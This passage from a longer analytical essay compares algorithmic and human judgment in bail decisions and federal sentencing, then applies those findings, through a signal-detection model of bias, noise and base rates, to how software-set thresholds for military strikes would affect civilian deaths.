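Most of these older studies used small formulas and a few hundred cases. Bail allows a much larger test, because American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail defendants before trial or release them. The decision is meant to depend on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning algorithm on New York City cases to make that prediction and compared it with the judges.

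Kleinberg et al. (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated that using an algorithm for bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same share of defendants jailed, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. These figures come from a policy simulation that assumes judges follow the algorithm. In the simulation, all categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. When Virginia gave its judges risk scores and let them decide, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

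The main difficulty in such a comparison is that the judges' own decisions determine which cases have known outcomes. This is called the selective-labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant commits a crime before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Suppose a judge jails a man because of a threat he made in the courtroom, which is not in his file. Released defendants with the same file will be less dangerous than he is, so an algorithm that learns from them will underestimate the danger he poses.

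Kleinberg and colleagues could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. They dealt with this partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In an invented example, two judges each receive 1,000 defendants, and chance assignment makes the two groups alike. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 commit a crime. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 75 do. The strict judge has jailed 100 more people and prevented only 15 crimes.

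The algorithm then ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and selects the 100 with the highest predicted risk for jail. That leaves 800, the same number as the strict judge released, and the court knows what all of them did because they all went free. If 60 of them committed a crime, that is 15 fewer than among the defendants the strict judge released, with the same number of people in jail.

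The method can test a rule that is stricter than the lenient judge, but it cannot show what would happen if the court released people whom even that judge jails. Estimating that requires a further assumption, for instance that jailed defendants would behave much like released ones with the same record. Parole studies have the same gap. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) describes a study that used machine learning to estimate that New York's parole board could safely have more than doubled its release rate. But most of the extra people the board would have released were still in prison, so nobody had seen how they would behave outside.

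The bail figures also don't show how much of the gain came from consistency. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Any common rule would remove a mistake that only one judge makes, but when many judges share a mistake, the algorithm gains by being less biased than they are.

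Rambachan also found that the benefit of replacing judges depends on whether policymakers care more about defendants turning up for trial or about keeping people out of jail. ScienceBlog reported improvements of up to 20 percent from his study, but the overall effect was ambiguous because policymakers differ in these priorities. Estimates from New York City show that a sophisticated algorithm can discriminate against Black defendants even when its training data leave out race and ethnicity.

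COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants using more than 130 undisclosed variables. American courts have consulted it for more than a million people, yet *Psychological AI* notes that it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. That finding comes from a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. It counts against COMPAS, but it does not show that judges would predict better than a good formula.

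The tie may also depend on the base rate, here the share of people who reoffend. In the data that Dressel and Farid used, the police rearrested 48 percent of people for some crime but only 11 percent for a violent one. People often neglect base rates even when they are told them, whereas a statistical formula takes them into account automatically. Human judges therefore compare better against a formula when about half the people reoffend than when few do. Accuracy can also mislead when the base rate is low. With a rate of 11 percent, a rule that predicted no violence by anyone would be right 89 percent of the time but would miss everyone who was rearrested for a violent crime.

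### Which of these gains carry over to targeting

In all these studies, researchers could compare predictions with a recorded outcome, such as a student's grades or whether a defendant returned to court. After an air strike, though, the record often comes from the army that carried it out. If engineers had trained software on US Africa Command's first report of the El Buur strike, the mother and daughter would have been labeled as correctly identified targets, and the software would have learned to identify similar people as targets.

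Selective labels are also a worse problem in war than in court. A judge who releases a defendant finds out whether that was a mistake, but an officer may never learn whether the man in the video was a fighter, whether or not the officer approves the strike. Kleinberg and colleagues' method could work in principle, since a duty roster assigns strike proposals to strict and lenient officers more or less by chance. But it needs reliable information about the people whom lenient officers killed and strict officers would have spared, so an army would have to investigate those deaths independently instead of counting each as a success.

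Without such information, an army can still write a rule based on its officers' judgments or give equal weight to a list of signs. It would then get the part of the gain that comes from consistency, which for Goldberg's typical psychologist was 0.03 out of 0.16. The rest requires better weights, which can't be learned without knowing the outcomes. Equal weights also work only if every sign points in a known direction. High marks almost always count in a student's favour, but a man who often changes his phone may be hiding from surveillance or buying cheap second-hand phones, and one who travels at night may be a fighter or a baker. If a rule has the direction of a sign wrong, applying it consistently repeats the error for everyone who shows that sign.

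The population also has to stay much the same. New York's courts handle similar kinds of cases from year to year, so data on last year's defendants help predict what this year's will do. War changes how civilians behave. Families flee, crowd into relatives' homes, share cars and phones, and move when the shelling stops, and a formula fitted before the fighting may classify all of this as suspicious. Opponents who learn what the software flags will also change their habits, while few psychiatric patients have any reason to do so.

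Unknown base rates are a further obstacle. In Goldberg's data 47 percent of the patients were psychotic, and exactly half the firms in the study of loan officers went bankrupt. Nobody knows what share of the men in a besieged town are fighters, and the share differs from street to street. A formula can still rank those men from most to least suspicious, but without the base rate an army cannot tell how many of the men above its threshold are civilians.

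Civilian decisions often need only a ranking. When critics objected that correlations ignore how much worse some mistakes are than others, Dawes answered that most social choices are comparative. A university with 20 places, for example, can admit the 20 top-ranked applicants. An army choosing whom to strike has no fixed number to select. The man ranked most suspicious in a village may still be a civilian, and then the army should strike no one there. If the army demands a set number of targets each week, it makes the decision comparative, and the software will fill the quota even when there are too few fighters.

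The two estimates from New York show that a court can use a more accurate formula to reduce crime or to jail fewer people. An army has a similar choice. Suppose it makes 100 strikes a month and 20 of them hit civilians by mistake. Better software cuts the share of mistakes from 20 to 15 percent. If the army still makes 100 strikes, 15 hit civilians by mistake. If it finds targets faster and makes 150 strikes, more than 22 do, so more civilians can die even though the software is more accurate than the experts.

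The conditions are easiest to meet when the target is a machine. Engineers can fly known aircraft and missiles past a radar and record how the software classifies each, so they can check its errors on both threats and harmless objects. A missile's speed and path also depend on physics, which an enemy can exploit but not change. This fits Heller's expectation that autonomous weapons will meet the legal standard sooner in the air and at sea than in cities. But a test range does not reproduce the real mix of airliners, friendly jets and missiles, so a classifier that does well there may face a very different base rate of threats in war.

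## What happened when sentencing rules replaced judges' discretion

Most of the prediction studies tested a formula while experts went on deciding the real cases. In criminal sentencing, the United States imposed a consistent rule on real decisions by judges who had been inconsistent. For federal crimes committed from 1 November 1987, judges had to follow guidelines that left them little choice about how long to send someone to prison. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Researchers could then compare sentences from before the guidelines, while they were binding, and after they became advisory.

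### How far the judges disagreed

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) was in effect a noise audit. Fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont received up to 30 case files by post, five a week, and wrote down the sentence they would impose for each. The first 20 files came from real cases that probation officers had picked because nothing about them was unusual.

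In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave at least 15 years and another twelve gave 8 years or less, so a few eccentric judges do not explain the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Judges with long experience also disagreed widely.

When Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges in 13 of the cases, hardly any were consistently harsh or lenient. One judge who was near the middle on average gave the lightest sentence in at least one case and the second heaviest in another. This is pattern noise, whereas the harsh and lenient judges that lawyers often blame for differences in sentences would produce level noise. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, later noted that some judges were lenient with drug traffickers and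 hard on white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse.

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), a national survey, measured both kinds of noise in the prison terms that 208 federal judges chose for the same 16 invented cases of robbery and fraud. Each case was a card with seven facts, such as the offender's age and record. The facts of the case explained 45 percent of the variance in prison terms, and the judges' general severity explained 21 percent. Another 23 percent came from judges giving different weight to the same fact, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Differences between judges therefore accounted for about 44 percent of the variance, almost as much as the cases did. Making the judges equally severe on average would have removed slightly less than half of their disagreement.

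Such exercises may exaggerate the disparity between judges. No one went to prison as a result, so the judges may have taken less care than usual. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) cites a reanalysis of the 1974 data that attributed much of the spread to different guesses about parole. At that time a parole board decided when to release a prisoner, so two judges who chose six years and nine years may both have wanted the defendant to serve four.

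### How the grid works

Congress ordered the guidelines in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Liberals supported the law because they objected to unequal treatment, and conservatives partly because they thought judges were too lenient. The guidelines are built around a grid of 258 boxes, with 43 offence levels down the side and six categories of criminal history across the top. The judge looks up the starting level for the crime, adds or subtracts levels for listed circumstances, scores the defendant's past convictions, and finds the box where the two results meet. The box gives a range in months, and the top of the range is usually no more than about 25 percent above the bottom.

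In the 2018 edition, for example, robbery started at level 20. The judge added two levels if the money belonged to a bank and could take off three for a prompt guilty plea, which left 19. At that level a first offender faced 30 to 37 months, and someone in the third criminal-history category faced 37 to 46.

While the guidelines were binding, a judge could leave the range in only two situations. The first was when the prosecutor requested it for a defendant who had helped convict others, which accounted for nearly 20 percent of cases by the mid-1990s. The second was when the case involved a circumstance the Commission had not adequately considered, which accounted for another 10 to 12 percent.

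Nobody could fit the grid's weights to correct answers, because no record of correct sentences exists. Engineers can fit a formula that predicts whether a defendant will return to court, because courts record who returns. The grid could make judges agree on a sentence, but nobody could use data to show that the sentence was right. Judgments of proportionality also lack a record of correct answers.

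### The gap between judges before and after

Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so over a few years the judges in one office receive similar caseloads, and differences between their average sentences reflect the judges themselves. Anderson and colleagues used this random assignment to compare judges in 77,201 cases from 26 offices between 1981 and 1993.

| | 1986–87, before the guidelines | 1988–93, after |
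|---|---|---|
| Average sentence | 29 months | 35 months |
| Expected gap between two judges, as a share of the average | 17% | 11% |
| Expected gap between two judges, in months | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The gap shrank by about a third as a share of the average sentence, but by only one month in absolute terms, because sentences had grown longer.

A comparison of averages misses pattern noise, the disagreement between judges over particular kinds of cases, because it can cancel out within each judge's average. The grid sets a range for every type of crime, so it probably removed more disagreement than the table shows. But the guidelines may not have caused all of the reduction. In 1986 Congress had passed mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which also limited judges' discretion, and about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not fall under the guidelines. Before the reform, the parole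 board had used its own grid, so the time people served may already have varied less than their sentences.

### What happened when the rule became advice

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. In 2007, its decision in *Gall* made it harder for appeal courts to overturn sentences outside the guideline range, and *Kimbrough* let judges leave that range based on a disagreement with the Commission's policy.

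The gap between judges' sentences then widened. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked more than 600,000 defendants to their judges. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also reports that the differences doubled.

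Yang's figures can be roughly compared with the earlier ones by converting them to the average gap between two judges picked at random, which is about 1.13 standard deviations if judges' severity follows a bell curve. That gap was 2.9 months before *Booker* and 6.0 months after 2007. When Anderson and colleagues counted only convicted defendants, the gap was 5.7 months before the guidelines and 4.4 months in the guidelines' early years. Measured in months, judges after 2007 were therefore about as far apart as they had been before the guidelines.

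Relative to the length of sentences, the gap after *Booker* was smaller than before the guidelines. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, equates two months with 4 percent of the average sentence, so the average was about 50 months. A gap of 6.0 months is 12 percent of that, compared with 17 percent before the guidelines. This is only an estimate because the courts and methods differ between the studies, but it suggests that the guidelines kept some of their influence after they stopped being binding. Yang also found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the binding version.

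Judges also used their new freedom unevenly. According to Yang's draft, some judges in the Boston courthouse kept sentencing below the range in about 16 percent of cases, as they had before, while others did so in as many as 53 percent. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing*, which covers over 370,000 cases from fiscal years 2007 to 2011, shows large differences between judges in the same district. The Sentencing Commission concluded in its 2012 report that outcomes increasingly depended on which judge got the case. Yang considers that report only suggestive because it did not account for differences in the judges' caseloads.

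In a 2010 Commission survey, 75 percent of the judges who responded said that advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent chose the binding ones.

### The average moved as well

Mean squared error is squared noise plus squared bias, so it puts the noise that the guidelines removed and any bias they added on the same scale. Dividing the gaps in the table by 1.13 gives standard deviations of 4.3 months before the guidelines and 3.5 months after. Squared noise therefore fell from about 19 to about 12, a reduction of 7. Over the same years, the average sentence rose by 6 months. If the old average was right, the rise added a squared bias of 36, about five times the reduction in squared noise.

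Removing pattern noise would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Pattern noise was slightly larger than level noise in the 1981 survey, so it would be about 20 on this scale. If the grid had eliminated all of it, the total gain would have been 27, still less than 36.

The old average may, of course, have been too low. Suppose the right average was *x* months above it. The squared bias then went from *x*² to (6 − *x*)², and the reform reduced total error if:

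*x*² − (6 − *x*)² + noise removed > 0

This simplifies to 12*x* > 36 − noise removed. If the noise removed was 7, the reform was an improvement as long as the right average sentence was at least 2.4 months above the old one. If it was 27, the right average had to be only about 0.75 months above the old one. Whether the guidelines made sentences more accurate therefore depends mostly on how severe sentences should be, which can't be determined by studying disagreement between judges.

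New mandatory minimums and a larger share of drug cases contributed to the six-month rise, along with the guidelines. The six-month figure also understates the increase in punishment, because the 1984 law abolished parole. The same law paired consistency with severity by requiring the Commission both to reduce disparity and to set sentences for repeat offenders at or near the legal maximum.

### Discretion moved to the prosecutors

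Before the guidelines, the judge decided last and could make up for a prosecutor's harshness or leniency. Under the guidelines, the sentence followed largely from charges and facts that other people supplied. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an undercover agent who decides how much of a drug to buy from a suspect. Because the offence level depends on the quantity, the agent partly decides the sentence.

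Prosecutors gained the most influence, since they choose the charge and decide whether to request a lower sentence for a defendant who has cooperated. Their offices used this power very differently. In 1994 judges gave reductions for cooperation in 8.5 percent of cases in Connecticut and in 49.3 percent in eastern Pennsylvania. Comparing judges within one courthouse would not reveal that difference, though it matters to a defendant as much as which judge hears the case.

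Yang found that prosecutors also seem to react to the judge, applying mandatory minimums to some eligible defendants but not others depending on who is hearing the case. Proposals to reduce disparity by binding judges again may therefore overlook a large part of the problem.

Researchers disagree about how *Booker* affected racial disparities in sentencing. Yang found that Black defendants received two months more than comparable white defendants after the decision, and that prosecutors responded to judges' new freedom by charging Black defendants with crimes that carried mandatory minimum sentences. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, which follows cases from arrest to sentence, reports no evidence that the racial gap grew. Fischman and Schanzenbach, in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, conclude that judges' discretion probably reduces racial disparities.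 If they are right, some of the bias came from the rules, and judges who departed from them were offsetting it.

### The same ratio for every defendant

The treatment of crack cocaine is the clearest case of a contested judgment built into the rules. Crack is powder cocaine cooked with baking soda so that people can smoke it. Under a 1986 law, selling 5 grams of crack carried the same five-year minimum sentence as selling 500 grams of powder. The ten-year minimum began at 50 grams of crack or 5 kilograms of powder. The Commission then built this 100-to-1 ratio into the grid, so it affected sentences for other quantities too.

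Supporters of the ratio believed crack was more addictive than powder and caused more violence. The Commission came to think the ratio greatly exaggerated the difference. In 1995 it proposed treating the two drugs alike, but Congress rejected the change. In most years more than 80 percent of the people sentenced for crack in federal courts were Black, so they received most of the extra prison time.

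Anderson and colleagues define disparity as variation caused by who makes the decision, so none of this counts as disparity in their figures. If every judge gives a dealer with 50 grams of crack at least ten years, while a dealer with 50 grams of powder faces no minimum, the judges agree perfectly.

The 2007 decision in *Kimbrough* allowed judges who thought this ratio too harsh to go below the range for crack, though not below the minimum that Congress had set. Some judges did so and others did not, which made sentences for crack less consistent but, if the ratio was a mistake, also less biased on average. In 2010, 24 years after setting the original ratio, Congress raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams, which cut the ratio to about 18 to 1.

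### What carries over to lethal decisions

An army that replaces its officers' separate limits on civilian deaths with one limit in software is doing something similar to what Congress did with sentencing in 1984. Both changes reduce the variation between decisions and also set their average. Liberals and conservatives both supported the sentencing guidelines, and people who want fewer arbitrary deaths and people who want fewer restrictions on attacks can likewise both support a common limit. That limit may therefore be more permissive than most officers' own limits were.

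Discretion is also likely to shift to the people who supply the software's inputs rather than disappear. If software recommends a strike whenever a man's score passes a threshold, the analyst who records that a certain phone belongs to him has a role like that of the agent who decides how much cocaine to buy. A noise audit of the officers who approve strikes would not detect disagreement among the analysts. To detect it, an army would have to give several analysts the same raw intelligence and compare what they enter.

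After *Booker* allowed judges to reject the grid's range, disagreement between them roughly doubled. Decision-support systems also make recommendations that people may reject, so an army that lets officers overrule its software should expect to lose part of the gain in consistency. Some of the officers' departures may still correct a bad rule, as judges' departures did in crack sentencing.

A common rule is also easier to change than hundreds of judges' separate habits. Congress amended the crack cocaine thresholds without having to persuade each judge that the old ones were wrong. A change to a targeting program's threshold would likewise apply to every later strike.

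But a prison sentence takes years to carry out, and a court can shorten it. Suppose a rule wrongly gives 100 people a year ten years in prison instead of five. If Congress corrects the rule after four years and applies the change to everyone already sentenced, nobody has yet served more than the right term. A targeting rule that wrongly kills 100 people a year will have killed 400 by the time the army corrects it after four years. Legislators do not always apply a correction to people already sentenced, but they can still do so later, while those people are alive. People sentenced under the old crack minimums could not ask a court to apply the 2010 thresholds to them until a further law passed in 2018.

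The defendant also has a lawyer, hears the evidence and can appeal if the judge has put the case in the wrong cell of the grid. A man whom software has classed as a fighter normally does not know it, so he cannot point out, for example, that the phone linked to him belongs to his brother. A court uses the grid only after a guilty plea or a conviction, so the grid plays no part in deciding whether the court has the right person. The sentencing evidence therefore applies most directly to rules about how much civilian harm to accept, and gives much less support to software that decides who is a target.

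## How bias and noise turn into deaths at a strike threshold

The identity for mean squared error works for quantities such as prison terms and casualty estimates, where an error can be small or large. It can mislead badly when the answer is yes or no, as when an army decides whether to attack a man.

Much of the squared error in judgments of suspicion does no harm, because an error leads to a death only if it moves the judgment across the threshold, the level of suspicion above which the army strikes. An officer may greatly overrate how suspicious one civilian looks and still hold fire, while a tiny mistake about another civilian leads to a strike that kills him.

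Noise can even protect people. If 31 of 100 officers would approve a strike on a civilian, the majority is right, and he would be safe if all the officers agreed with it. If 54 would approve it, the majority is wrong, and he is spared only if one of the other 46 makes the decision. *Optimal Linear Combination of Classifiers* (2021) shows that in machine learning, too, more variation lowers the expected error if the average prediction is wrong. For this reason, as *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) notes, researchers cannot average bias and variance separately over a set of yes-or-no questions. Nor can an army calculate one figure for bias and one for noise across all its targets and add them.

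### A model with one threshold

Signal detection theory offers a better model. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to all kinds of yes-or-no questions, including whether a plane intends to attack a ship. The paper illustrates the theory with glaucoma. People with the disease usually have higher eye pressure, so a doctor can set a threshold and diagnose glaucoma when the pressure is above it.

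For targeting, let each person have a score for how much they really look like a fighter on the available evidence. An officer perceives that score with some error:

perceived score = score + bias + random deviation

The deviation follows a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation is the noise. The officer strikes if the perceived score exceeds the threshold. For a civilian, the probability of a mistaken strike is:

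false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((threshold − score − bias) / noise)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that lies below *z*. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) uses the same bell-curve assumption to calculate a classifier's error rate from the mean and variance of its estimates.

The noise in this formula includes differences between officers' thresholds. An officer who strikes at 1.5 when the rule says 2 makes the same decisions as one who follows the rule but adds 0.5 to every score. These differences can be very large. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where more than 250 technicians inspected them for cracks using either ultrasound or electrical currents. According to Swets and colleagues, some technicians raised no false alarms, while others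 reported cracks in nearly every uncracked specimen.

### Ten thousand civilians

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 civilians, 9,000 score 0 and the other 1,000, who resemble fighters, score 1.5. Those 1,000 might include a man who carries a rifle because of local lawlessness or someone digging beside a road. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) discusses both kinds of doubtful case. Fighters score 3, the strike threshold is 2 and the officers' noise is 1.

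An unbiased officer has a 1 − Φ(2), or 2.3 percent, chance of striking an ordinary civilian and a 1 − Φ(0.5), or 31 percent, chance of striking a lookalike. The officers therefore strike about 513 civilians, and they hit 84 percent of the fighters. A machine with no noise and no bias strikes no civilians and hits every fighter, because only the fighters score above 2.

If the officers and the machine both have a bias of 0.6 against the lookalikes, for instance because they treat a rifle as stronger evidence than it is, the lookalikes' average perceived score rises to 2.1, just above the threshold.

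| | Ordinary civilians struck, of 9,000 | Lookalikes struck, of 1,000 | All civilians struck | Fighters hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, no bias | 205 | 309 | 513 | 84% |
| Officers, bias of 0.6 | 205 | 540 | 745 | 84% |
| Machine, no bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine, bias of 0.6 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

(Rounding explains why the first row seems to add up to 514.)

The biased machine scores much better on squared error than the equally biased officers. For a lookalike, its squared error is 0.6², or 0.36, while theirs is 0.36 + 1, or 1.36. Yet the machine kills all the lookalikes and the officers kill about half.

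The biased machine strikes every lookalike but no ordinary civilians, so whether it kills fewer civilians than officers do depends on the number of lookalikes. If *L* of the 10,000 civilians are lookalikes, the machine strikes *L* people, and officers with the same bias strike 0.0228 × (10,000 − *L*) + 0.540 × *L*. The machine kills fewer civilians than these officers if *L* is below about 471, and fewer than unbiased officers if *L* is below about 319.

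Removing the noise also changes who dies. Under the officers, every civilian runs some risk, and most of the lookalikes survive if there is no bias. The biased machine kills everyone in one tenth of the population and no one in the rest. A herdsman who carries a rifle therefore has good reason to prefer the officers, even though a shopkeeper without one is safer with the machine. Since lookalikes often share a trade or a district, the deaths may be concentrated in a few communities.

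### How the base rate changes the share of wrong strikes

The number of civilians struck does not reveal what share of all strikes are wrong. That also depends on the base rate, the share of fighters among the people the army assesses. If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *h* the share of fighters hit, then:

share of strikes that are wrong = (1 − *b*) × *f* / ((1 − *b*) × *f* + *b* × *h*)

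This example again uses 10,000 people, but the total now includes the fighters, and one civilian in ten is still a lookalike. At a base rate of 1 percent, there are 100 fighters. Unbiased officers strike 84 of them and 508 civilians, so 86 percent of their strikes are wrong. At a base rate of 30 percent, the same officers strike 2,524 fighters and 359 civilians, so 12 percent of their strikes are wrong.

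| Share of strikes that hit civilians | 1% are fighters | 30% are fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, no bias | 86% | 12% |
| Officers, bias of 0.6 | 90% | 17% |
| Machine, no bias | 0% | 0% |
| Machine, bias of 0.6 | 91% | 19% |

The officers are equally skilled in both columns. If an army tests a system on a battlefield full of fighters and then uses it in a city, most of its strikes may therefore go wrong even though the system hasn't changed.

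Blood tests for HIV had a similar problem. Swets and colleagues report that manufacturers chose the tests' thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. The thresholds stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people, in groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. In a workforce where about 3 employees in 1,000 had the virus, six out of seven people who still tested positive after a second, more conclusive test would have been uninfected.

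Intelligence agencies often search for people who are much rarer than that. The US National Security Agency's leaked *SKYNET* slides (2012) describe how it searched about 55 million phone records in Pakistan for people who used their phones like a handful of known couriers. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the program could achieve a false-positive rate of 0.18 percent if it missed half of the couriers. Among 55 million people, that rate would wrongly flag about 99,000. If there were 1,000 couriers and the program found 500, about 199 out of every 200 people it flagged would be innocent.

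The program also flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report (Nextgov, *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?*, 2016). In the model, a reporter like him is a lookalike. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* notes that nobody outside the agency knows what it did with the names, so these are estimates of false suspicion, not of deaths.

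### What each kind of error costs

A higher threshold protects civilians but spares more fighters, some of whom will go on to kill people. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter, *C* the cost of killing a civilian and *M* the cost of sparing a fighter. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Striking costs less when:

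*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, derives the same rule. If a spared fighter would kill an average of one person, and all lives count equally, the army should strike when *p* exceeds 50 percent. If he would kill an average of 0.25 people, the threshold rises to 80 percent. If he would kill an average of four, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and the army would strike people who are four times as likely to be civilians as fighters.

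Haque (2012) considers that last result unacceptable, arguing in *Killing in the Fog of War* that killing a civilian is worse than failing to prevent a death, so a soldier must at least reasonably believe that someone is a combatant before attacking, whatever the stakes. Above that minimum, the certainty required rises with the harm a mistake would cause. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the minimum should be a preponderance of the evidence, and that once it is met, treating killing as worse than failing to prevent a death counts the same consideration twice.

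Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could still accept a minimum like Haque's, because armies estimate *M* themselves and can easily exaggerate it. In ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026), current and former US officials said that the Trump administration had inflated threat assessments. If an army uses this formula, overestimating the threat lowers the threshold even though nobody has openly decided to accept more civilian deaths.

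The formula uses a probability, but an officer or a machine starts with a score. To convert the score to a probability, an army has to know the base rate, the share of people being assessed who are fighters. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) therefore argue that nobody can place a threshold sensibly without it. If striking a civilian and sparing a fighter are equally bad errors, an officer should strike only if the evidence is at least N times as likely to come from a fighter as from a civilian, where N is the number of civilians per fighter. N is about 2.3 at a base rate of 30 percent and 99 at a base rate of 1 percent.

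For the unbiased officers in the example, the best threshold is then about 1.9 at the higher base rate and 3.8 at the lower one. At 3.8, they would strike about 11 civilians and miss 79 of the 100 fighters, for a total of 90 mistakes, compared with 524 at a threshold of 2. An army that never fired would make 100 mistakes, so when fighters are rare and judgments are this noisy, even the best threshold is only slightly better than holding fire.

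A machine that kills more civilians can also be justified if it misses fewer threats. In the original example, the biased machine strikes about 255 more civilians than the equally biased officers, but it hits the 16 percent of fighters whom they miss. If there are 1,000 fighters, the machine saves more lives overall if each missed fighter would kill more than about 1.6 people. With 100 fighters, that threshold rises to about 16.

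### Who chooses the threshold

The law of war does not set a numerical threshold for strikes. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". Schmitt and Schauss point out that states have never read this as forbidding every attack in which some doubt remains, and that the treaty does not specify how much doubt is too much. They leave that judgment to the "reasonable" commander.

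States have added their own standards. Michael Schmitt's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) lists "reasonable certainty" from American rules in Iraq, "substantial doubt" from the British manual and "near certainty" from US counterterrorism strikes. Officers can apply such phrases without agreeing on what they mean. Software that strikes above a certain score needs a number, so someone has to decide whether "reasonable certainty" means 80 or 95 percent.

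Schmitt objects to treating certainty as a single fixed threshold, because attackers may accept more doubt when a target is more valuable. In the formula, a more valuable target has a higher *M* and therefore a lower threshold. Programmers could build in this adjustment, but whoever enters the value of each target would then help set the threshold.

Political leaders influence the threshold through rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) defines as directives on when, where, how and against whom the military may use force. Leaders can change these rules quickly. The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes* reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed a directive that loosened limits on air strikes and broadened the range of people US forces may target. Strikes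 had previously focused on senior leaders of terrorist organizations. In March 2026, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war with Iran. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports both that promise and a memo in which the head of US Central Command reminded commanders of their duty to protect civilians.

Users of targeting software make some of these choices too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that users of software from the American company Palantir choose how far around a target the software checks for protected sites, which data it searches and how many of these checks it runs.

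A consistent system puts any such choice fully into effect. Suppose leaders lower the threshold in the example from 2 to 1.4, and there is no bias. The machine, which struck no civilians before, strikes all 1,000 lookalikes. The officers, if they all obey, kill about 1,267 civilians instead of 513. That is still more than the machine kills, but the order adds 1,000 deaths with the machine and about 754 with the officers. If half the officers quietly keep to the old threshold, the officers kill only about 890 civilians, fewer than the machine.

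The machine's consistency also makes a strict policy more effective. If the machine has a bias of 0.6 against the lookalikes, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.2 saves all 1,000 of them, and the machine still hits every fighter. For officers with the same bias, that change saves about 160 civilians and lowers the share of fighters they hit from 84 to 79 percent.

### Where the model is too simple

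The unbiased machine makes no mistakes in this example only because civilians and fighters never have the same score. In real life they often do, just as some healthy eyes have higher pressure than some eyes with glaucoma. If a herdsman and a fighter look identical on the available evidence, a consistent machine must strike both or spare both. Removing noise would not help it tell them apart, though better evidence could.

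Automation also doesn't remove sensor noise. A drone that films the same man at noon and at dusk produces different images, and the software may score them differently. Suppose the officers' total noise of 1 combines sensor noise of 0.5 with judgment noise of about 0.87 (the squares of the two add up to the square of the total). The machine removes only the judgment noise. Without bias, it strikes about 159 civilians and misses 2 percent of the fighters. With the bias of 0.6, it strikes about 580 civilians, fewer than the 745 that equally biased officers strike, because poor images make some lookalikes seem harmless.

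The example includes only one assessment per person, which favors the officers, because an army that watches a town for a year may judge the same people many times. If unbiased officers judged every civilian afresh each month, within a year they would strike about 24 percent of the ordinary civilians and nearly all the lookalikes, or about 3,160 people in total. The biased machine would strike all 1,000 lookalikes in the first month and nobody after that, as long as people's appearance stayed the same. Real officers would strike somewhat fewer people than 3,160, because they can look up earlier assessments and may remember people they have already cleared.

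The model also counts only the target's death in each strike. A missile fired at a fighter in an apartment block may kill his neighbours too, so hitting more fighters can kill more civilians.

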